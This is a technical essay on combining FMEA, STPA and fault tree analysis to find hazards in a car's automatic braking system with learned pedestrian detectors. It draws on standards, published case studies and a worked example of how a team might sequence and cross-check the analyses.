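| Collect data | Drivers record fewer night journeys than the team requested | Monitor the recordings as they arrive |
| Preprocess data | Labels omit people whom the labellers could hardly see | Check and clean the labels |
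| Validate the model | The test images come from the same drives as the training images, which hides the problem | Collect an independent test set |

Each cause needs a different repair, and buying more images would fix at most two of them. An STPA of the car alone would not separate these causes, but one that includes the development process could.

Like FMEA, STPA covers component failures, as Leveson notes in *STPA Handbook*, and it found more causes for each hazard than FMEA did in Sulaman and colleagues' comparison. Still, *System Theoretic Approach for Determining Causal Factors of Quality Loss*, Goerges's 2013 thesis applying STPA at the engine maker Cummins, describes FMEA as proven effective at the component level but less effective for interactions and software flaws.

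The evidence supports a narrower claim than FMEA's defenders make, namely that FMEA, unlike STPA, requires the team to write down a control for every cause and rate how well that control would detect the problem.

### Ratings, contracts and audits

STPA produces no risk number, so VDA says a team that wants one must also carry out an FMEA. According to VDA, fault tree analysis doesn't provide a ranking either, unless reliable failure data exist. An FMEA worksheet also assigns each action to a named person with a deadline, which an auditor can check. A standard format helps a carmaker combine its suppliers' analyses, which VDA says are harder to share when methods, rating criteria and software tools differ.

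The ranking is only as reliable as the ratings, however, and PTC concedes that it can be highly subjective. With a severity of 10 and a detection rating of 4, an occurrence rating of 4 gives a High action priority, while a rating of 3 gives a Low one. Two engineers whose occurrence ratings differ by one point would therefore disagree about whether the company has to act.

The critics' claim that ratings for learned components are guesses is too harsh for a finished detector, because the team can measure how often it misses pedestrians. The claim is fairer for the training process. If the labellers overlooked people in dark clothing, the mistake stays in the data set and has no obvious frequency to rate. Schmitt and colleagues introduced new criteria for all three ratings in 2026 because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning. Clearer criteria should help engineers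 agree with each other, but the ratings they agree on could still be wrong.

### Familiarity

FMEA is widespread, but teams don't always use it well. Ranjith (2026), in *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices*, writes that most companies still use FMEA methods for such devices. Carlson, in *FMEA Success Factors*, reports that engineers' opinions of FMEA range from "waste of time" to "powerful tool", and asks why its application varies so much after decades of use. ReliaSoft's *Key Factors for Effective FMEAs* lists leaving high-risk failure modes unaddressed among teams' mistakes.

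People who work on machine learning may also know FMEA less well than car engineers do. In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners, from six companies, whose work included assessing the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Only two had engineering job titles. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed each for about ten minutes. The order of the methods alternated between interviews.

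Participants thought that both FMEA and STPA would give their work more structure. Many already knew procedures resembling FMEA, but parts of STPA were unfamiliar. They expected STPA to need more training and wanted concrete evidence that it worked before trying it. One product manager thought both methods were so far from the company's engineering culture that it would have to hire a new type of person.

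These answers give the familiarity argument some support, but they are first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, and they concern social harms instead of crashes. The argument also weakens as companies train more people in other methods. Familiarity also does not make FMEA easy, since VDA says that applying it to software takes a lot of work and a high level of expertise.

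### Component errors inside emergent hazards

At the Torc event, one speaker argued that making each learned component safer leaves fewer unknown problems to find in the assembled vehicle. This is right about errors that the two detectors share. If the braking team corrects its labels and cuts each detector's miss rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and the correlation between their errors stays at 0.3, joint misses fall by about half, from 307 to 152 per 100,000 pedestrians, though the hazard is still emergent.

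Better components do not help with the late stop or the overturned lorry, because no component makes an error in either case. They can even do harm, as the more accurate camera detector did because its confidence scores were lower. Schmitt and colleagues recognise that integrating a model can introduce failures, but they list as the remedy a performance threshold that the model must meet before deployment, and the new camera detector met its threshold.

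An FMEA can also lead the team to choose the wrong fix. According to 2016 lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the method tends to encourage redundancy, which often leads to inefficient solutions. If a row in the FMEA lists "misses a pedestrian", for example, the natural response is to add a second detector, but it may share the first one's errors.

### The critics' rejoinders

Critics worry that people will mistake a full worksheet for a complete analysis. VDA itself warns that FMEA does not guarantee completeness, because it leaves out risks from unspecified states. It considers this limitation especially significant for software, where emergent behaviour can occur.

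A prefilled worksheet makes the mistake easier. Schmitt and colleagues recommend theirs as a checklist to ensure that a team has missed no critical step, and as evidence that the team developed the model "with the highest level of rigor". Yet their paper pairs the failure "incorrect algorithm selection" with automatic tuning of the algorithm's settings, which would not show that a different algorithm works better. In their talk two months later, they suggested comparing several models, which would show this. A team that had copied the original row would have filled in every column without addressing the failure.

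Artificial intelligence may further weaken the link between a full worksheet and careful thought. VDA's (2026) volume on AI in quality management includes "AI-powered FMEA" among its applications. If software drafts the rows, the number of rows is weak evidence of how hard the engineers looked for problems.

None of this shows that a worksheet has misled anyone, and the assessor who spoke at the Torc event would clearly not have accepted one alone. Researchers could test the claim by giving assessors a long worksheet that omits a known hazard in a system and counting how many approve the system.

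Another objection is that FMEA diverts effort from more important work. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes call it inefficient because analysts examine unimportant failures along with important ones, sometimes over thousands of pages. VDA agrees that existing risk analyses often take too much time and labour, and says they may still overlook interfaces and operating conditions. But it also says an STPA takes much longer to document than a classical analysis. Neither source gives measurements to support these claims. In Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment, students finished sooner with FMEA than with STPA, so a company that replaced FMEA with STPA might not save much time.

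Critics also suspect that calling the methods complementary lets each team assume that another is covering the gaps. In the braking project, the FMEA team could leave joint misses to the engineers who analyse dependent failures, while those engineers check only the wiring and the power supply. Both teams would then complete their analyses without examining joint misses.

The interviews by Rismani and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this. One product manager did not know whether the research team or the product managers had to check that a test data set was representative. Others said that the team assessing a component may have no power to act on what it finds. They were describing ethical reviews in general, not a division of labour between FMEA and STPA. But a company where it is unclear who checks a data set will probably also struggle to establish who should look for errors that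 two detectors share.

### Where the two sides disagree

The ML FMEA's developers and its critics now agree that a system-level analysis should come first, but they want it for different purposes. The developers use it to set severity ratings and decide how rigorous the work on each component must be. Leveson and Thomas treat it as the main analysis and consider component causes where they could lead to an unsafe command. In the braking project, this difference affects whether anyone questions the tracker's five-frame limit before the team spends months improving the detectors.

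The sides also differ on how to use limited time. Suppose the braking team has 200 hours left before launch. It could find out why the camera detector misses people in dark clothing, or it could test the detectors, tracker and planner together under hard braking. Defenders of FMEA would lean towards investigating the misses, because the team knows they happen and can kill. Critics would favour the joint test because it could reveal a hazard nobody has listed. The better choice depends on which kind of hazard causes more crashes, and none of the studies comparing the methods measured that.

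The two sides' hardest disagreement is over how far an assessor should count a completed FMEA as evidence that a system will behave safely. Companies that build autonomous vehicles often prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. At the Torc event, one speaker explained that this argument needs both evidence from simulations and road tests and evidence that the developers followed a sound process, and placed the ML FMEA in the second group. A completed worksheet can show that the braking team looked for causes of missed pedestrians at every step of training, but it cannot show that the car will brake for whatever is in its path.

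## How to combine the methods on one system

A braking team that wants both a detailed search for causes and an analysis of the whole car can apply several methods separately and merge the results, feed the results of one method into another, or derive every analysis from one model of the system. Few precedents exist for combining methods on systems with learned components. In the survey by Qi and colleagues, 17 of the 31 papers modified STPA or joined it to another method or tool, but only one added fault trees and none added FMEA.

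### Merging separate lists

Separate analyses are the easiest to organise because the company can use its existing staff and software. Analysts who haven't seen each other's work also can't copy each other's omissions.

Separate lists also let a team estimate how many hazards it has missed. Suppose the braking team's FMEA has 20 hazards, its STPA has 24, and 12 are on both lists. The STPA analysts found 12 of the FMEA's 20 hazards, or 60 percent. If they also found 60 percent of all hazards, the total is 24 / 0.6 = 40. The two lists contain 32 different hazards, so about eight are on neither. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. The calculation assumes the two groups of analysts miss hazards independently. If both tend to miss the same ones, as the two detectors do with pedestrians, the true total is higher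 than the estimate.

The drawback is that the two lists have to be merged. Analysts describe the same hazard in different words, as they did in Sulaman and colleagues' comparison, so someone has to decide which entries match. Merging also doesn't require anyone to consider how a failure on one list might combine with an unsafe command on the other.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* describes an example involving a robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) first drew a diagram of the procedure in eight stages, then applied both STPA and SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) to it. In SHARD, analysts ask whether each action could be missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. SHARD is a different method from FMEA, but in both, analysts take one item at a time and consider how it could deviate.

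They merged the results at the level of requirements, refining all 19 original requirements and adding eight. Labels show which method each requirement came from: 13 from SHARD alone, seven from STPA alone and seven from both. For example, SHARD led to the rule that a request to stop must work whatever the user interface is doing. STPA led to a check on the patient's wellbeing before each exposure. Both methods contributed to the requirement that the X-ray stay locked until the patient's posture is stable, the robot's arms are still, and the patient and radiographer have agreed to proceed.

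Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards. Their study can't test this, because they deliberately limited STPA to mistakes by radiographers and patients and left technical faults to SHARD. The labels therefore reflect how they divided the work. Labelling is still worth copying, because an engineer who wants to relax a requirement can see which analysis to reopen.

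### Feeding one method into another

A team can use the results of one method in another. An STPA scenario can become a row in an FMEA worksheet, where the team rates it and assigns an action. An FMEA row can supply a cause for an STPA scenario or a basic event for a fault tree. Reusing results avoids duplicate work, but it also carries over the first analysis's omissions to the second.

*Applying System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to Hazard Analysis* (Song, 2012) describes how the results of STPA were used in the FMEA of the Darlington shutdown system. Each of the system's three channels has a computer that can vote to shut down the reactor, and two votes trigger a shutdown. Song analysed a single function, the vote to shut down when neutron power exceeds a limit. The worksheet listed unsafe control actions, such as the computer not sending its vote when power is too high,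 as top-level failure modes and their causes as lower-level ones. One chain of causes led from the computer to the operator, who can disable this vote at certain power levels and might do so at the wrong time.

The STPA added hazards and causes to the worksheet, but none were significant because, as Song explains, other safety analyses had already dealt with them. This is a hard test for any additional method, since the system has a simple function and engineers had already studied it in several ways. The test is also incomplete, because Song had design documents only for the computer and marked the causes elsewhere in the control loop "to be decided".

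*A Novel Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment Approach* (2020) merges STPA and FMEA more completely, into a method called STPAFT. Its worksheet has control actions instead of functions, and unsafe control actions instead of failure modes. The FMEA part supplies the component causes and a risk rating, which STPA lacks. The rating is the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from ISO 26262. It runs from A to D and determines how strict the development process must be. It depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how easily people could avoid the harm.

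The example is the fuel gauge of a truck. If the system gives no warning when fuel is low, the truck may run out on a wet motorway and the vehicle behind may hit it. The analysis gives this event an ASIL of C and derives seven safety requirements from its causes. Most of the causes are ordinary faults, such as a bad cable, but one is that the measured fuel level changes rapidly on long bends and slopes. No component has failed in that case, so the example shows that an FMEA worksheet can record such a cause if STPA is done first. The paper describes the combination as superior at identifying causes, but it does not compare the results with those of either method alone.

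Translating an unsafe control action into a failure mode can lose information. The braking team's STPA includes the entry "the planner sends no brake command when a solid object is in the car's path". If someone shortens this to "no brake command" to fit the worksheet, the next engineer will look for a fault in the planner, even when the cause is the overturned lorry. The team should copy the whole sentence, including the condition that makes the missing command unsafe.

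In 2018, the Electric Power Research Institute, which had found no single method sufficient for nuclear plants, published Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems (HAZCADS), a method that joins STPA to fault trees. According to *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with STPA-Informed Fault Trees*, analysts insert the hazardous control actions from STPA into a fault tree, then sort the minimal cut sets by whether they involve physical components, digital components or both. The result for the braking system might look like this.

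| Minimal cut set | Category |
|---|---|
| The brake line leaks | Physical |
| The planner withdraws the brake command while the car is still approaching a pedestrian | Digital |
| Mud blocks the radar, and the planner's threshold rejects the camera detector's report | Both |

Nuclear engineers use the digital category to see what an attacker could achieve without touching any equipment. The braking team could use it to list hazards that require no broken hardware. Neither method alone would readily produce the third row, because it combines a physical fault with a badly chosen threshold.

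The detectors fit this method poorly because they send reports, not commands, and so have no unsafe control actions. A team that copied only unsafe control actions into the tree would leave out the detectors' errors. For this reason, some nuclear engineers have proposed a further category, unsafe information flows. *Hazard analysis for identifying common cause failures of digital safety systems* (Bao, Zhang and Shorthill, 2020) uses redundancy to guide a systems-theoretic analysis, which directs attention to components meant to back each other up. Putting an unsafe command into a fault tree also doesn't give it a probability, because a threshold set at 0.8 has no failure rate, unlike the leaking brake line.

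### Deriving every analysis from one model

HiP-HOPS, for example, produces both fault trees and an FMEA table from one annotated diagram, so engineers can regenerate both analyses when they change the diagram.

In *An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems*, Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi (2026) linked three analyses to one simulation model of an aircraft system. The system shakes the control column when the aircraft is close to stalling, and pushes it forward if the pilot does not respond. The researchers began with a functional hazard assessment, then drew fault trees for the most severe conditions, and finally applied STPA.

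| Method | Findings | Found only with this method |
|---|---|---|
| Functional hazard assessment | 8 failure conditions | 2 |
| Fault tree analysis | 12 minimal cut sets | 3 |
| STPA | 31 unsafe control actions | 9 |

Nanda and colleagues report that linking the analyses cut the time spent matching hazards to requirements by 30 percent over three rounds of testing. This is one of the few measured benefits of any combination.

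The nine additional findings are less convincing. The 31 entries include adjusting the control surfaces twice, with the same three types of error each time. The researchers highlight two discoveries that they say the other methods missed. One is an error in the measured angle of the wing to the airflow, with no warning to the pilot, but their functional hazard assessment already lists such an error and rates it catastrophic. Their STPA hazards also include "Malfunction in Sensor", which is a component failure. A team that starts STPA from malfunctions loses much of the method's advantage in finding hazards where nothing fails.

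The order of the steps creates another problem. In the last step, the team traces each unsafe control action back to a failure condition and a cut set, which is supposed to ensure that every hazard has a severity rating and a probability. But the nine new unsafe control actions have no matching failure condition or cut set, and the researchers describe no step for adding them to the earlier analyses.

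A shared model also gives the analyses a common weakness. If the braking team's model leaves out how the car tilts when it brakes, the fault tree, the FMEA and the STPA will all omit the hazard. Analysts working from separate descriptions might not all have left it out. A reasonable compromise is to keep one model for the connections and let someone who didn't build it draw the STPA control structure.

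### What the standards require

Carmakers can combine methods because ISO 26262 specifies processes for functional safety but does not limit which methods they use, according to *Integrating STPA into ISO 26262 Process for Requirement Development* (2017). The standard highly recommends both an inductive analysis, such as FMEA, and a deductive one, such as a fault tree, for system designs with an ASIL of C or D. Part 9 covers how to carry out these analyses and adds the analysis of dependent failures.

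The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 does not name STPA among its methods. In *Using STPA in an ISO 26262 compliant process*, Mallya (2015) compared STPA with the standard step by step, using a car battery's control system as the example, and concluded that STPA fits the standard if a team adds to STPA, without changing its existing steps. Nouri and colleagues note that ISO 21448 and the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping both recommend STPA. Engineers at the carmaker BYD also base functional safety design on STPA, as Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA*.

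SAE J3187, a 2022 guide to using STPA on vehicles, comes closest to recommending a particular combination. According to Nouri and colleagues, it describes fault trees or a design FMEA as better suited than STPA to subsystems. They object that using those methods there breaks the link between the carmaker's STPA and the supplier's analysis, so they propose Sub-STPA, a reduced version in which the supplier starts from the carmaker's safety requirements and models only its own subsystem. Eleven of the 14 experts they interviewed preferred Sub-STPA to a full STPA for a supplier. The interviewers did not ask whether FMEA would be better than Sub-STPA.

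Three other documents concern AI or autonomous products, and none of them prescribes a fixed combination of FMEA, fault trees and STPA.

| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Provisional specification, published in December 2024 | Safety of AI in road vehicles, including safety analysis, training data and monitoring in use |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, published in January 2024 | Functional safety and AI in any industry |
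| UL 4600 | American standard, third edition published in 2023 | Safety cases for autonomous products |

A company can't claim to comply with the technical report, because such reports contain guidance and no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 is a provisional specification, which ISO has to renew, replace or withdraw within three years, so its text may change by the end of 2027. A carmaker that follows UL 4600 has to argue that its product is acceptably safe, and can choose which analyses to cite as evidence.

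### One sequence for the braking system

The braking team could begin with an STPA of the car, its driver and the process that produces the detectors. The STPA identifies the hazards that the FMEA uses to rate severity, which is also the purpose of Step Zero in the ML FMEA. When the team asks why the planner might send no brake command for a solid object, one answer is that neither detector is required to report it, as with the overturned lorry.

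The team next draws a fault tree for "car does not brake for an obstacle". It adds conditions from the STPA as basic events, including "the object is stationary and of a kind that the camera detector does not report". An AND gate in the tree combines a miss by one detector with a miss by the other. The team asks whoever analyses dependent failures for a measured rate of both detectors missing together.

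The FMEA comes third and covers the components, the links between them and the steps of training. By then the team knows which distinctions matter. For example, the fault tree includes only misses of at least five frames, so the team can write separate rows for those and for shorter misses. In the row for the path from the camera detector to the planner, the team records that the 0.8 threshold depends on the old detector's scores.

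The team then uses the FMEA's findings to update the STPA and the fault tree. Suppose the FMEA of the training process shows that the same people labelled the data for both detectors and overlooked pedestrians in dark clothing. The team adds this as a cause in the STPA scenario for the shared miss and as a single event that affects both branches of the fault tree. It can then no longer multiply the two miss rates.

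| Hazard | Analysis that finds it | How the team measures it | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned lorry | STPA, by asking why the planner might not brake for a solid object | Track and simulator tests with stationary objects of many shapes | The carmaker's systems engineer, who can change both detectors' requirements |
| Outdated confidence threshold | Interface FMEA of the path from the camera detector to the planner | The new detector and the planner run together on recorded drives, with a list of every changed braking decision | The engineer who approves new versions of the detector |
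| Pedestrian missed by both detectors | Fault tree for the pair, then dependent failure analysis for shared causes | Joint tests that count each pedestrian once | The head of perception, who is responsible for both detectors |
| Miss lasting five frames or more | FMEA row for the length of a miss, or STPA for a brake command withdrawn too soon | Unbroken recordings, then closed-loop tests under hard braking | The head of the tracker team |

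The second column lists the analysis most likely to prompt the right question. Other methods can find the same hazards, and none of the listed analyses is certain to find them. The third column includes no FMEA, fault tree or STPA because these methods don't measure how often a learned component errs.

A team that already has an FMEA, as Ontario's engineers did at Darlington, doesn't have to start again. It can carry out the STPA without consulting the FMEA worksheet, so that the two analyses stay partly independent, and then compare their results and revise the worksheet.

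### Checking the links in both directions

The team should check that every end effect in the FMEA leads to a hazard in the STPA, and that every loss scenario in the STPA has an owner.

Suppose the FMEA has 240 rows. The team finds that 180 end with the car not keeping a safe distance from what is in its path, 35 end with the car slowing so suddenly that the vehicle behind cannot stop, and 24 have no effect on safety. In the remaining row, a brake actuator fails to release and leaves the car standing in a lane of moving traffic. Neither hazard on the team's top-down list covers a car that has already stopped, so the team should use this bottom-up finding to add a third. It should then ask which commands could cause the new hazard when the actuator works. For example, the planner might keep braking for an object that has gone.

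Nouri and colleagues apply the same rule to unsafe control actions. If one leads to no hazard on the list, they conclude that the list is incomplete and add the missing hazard.

Each loss scenario needs one named person with the authority to change the design. In the lorry example, the radar supplier could remove the filter for stationary echoes, but this would cause needless braking. The camera supplier could extend its labelling guide, but has no reason to if it doesn't know about the filter. If the team assigned the scenario to both suppliers, each could reasonably expect the other to act, so the person responsible has to be someone at the carmaker.

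The carmaker also has to check the end effects in its suppliers' worksheets. Twelve of the 14 experts interviewed by Nouri and colleagues said that subsystem suppliers do not receive the definition of the complete function. Eight said that suppliers usually lack the full list of driving scenarios. Without this information, a supplier can trace the effects of a missed pedestrian as far as the detector's output, but it can't determine which hazard results.

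The check finds broken links between entries, but not entries that are missing from every list. A hazard that no analyst has thought of leaves no blank cell. The check can also miss a link that is present but wrong. For example, the entry "covered by the radar detector" would pass a check for blank cells even if it were false.

### What testing and monitoring have to supply

Even after all these analyses, the team doesn't know what its detectors have learned. It can find out some of this from tests before release, and more from cars in use if it decides in advance what to record.

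One useful signal is the driver braking hard while the planner sends no command. Suppose 10,000 cars each travel 30 kilometres a day, and this happens once every 1,000 kilometres, mostly for harmless reasons. The team would receive 300 recordings a day. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take ten hours, which is reasonable for two people. The recordings would include lorries and shared misses only when the driver noticed them in time.

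To measure the joint miss rate, the team needs recordings that the detectors did not select. It could save short clips at fixed places and times, such as busy crossings in the evening, and have people label the pedestrians. With 1,000 pedestrians a day, ten days would give 10,000, enough to reveal a strong correlation between the detectors' errors. The clips would also show whether the rate changes with the seasons or after an update.

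Each event then goes to the owner of the matching scenario. If no scenario matches, the team writes a new one, finds an owner and repeats the check. If a recording shows that an occurrence rating was too low, the team revises the row and any fault tree that uses it.

Monitoring is slowest to reveal rare hazards, including the severe ones for which a warning would be most valuable. The fleet in this example travels 300,000 kilometres a day, so it would meet a situation that arises once in 100 million kilometres about once every 11 months. The first recording of such a situation may be of a crash. The team therefore depends on having identified rare, severe hazards during the analysis, or having met them in a simulator or on a test track.
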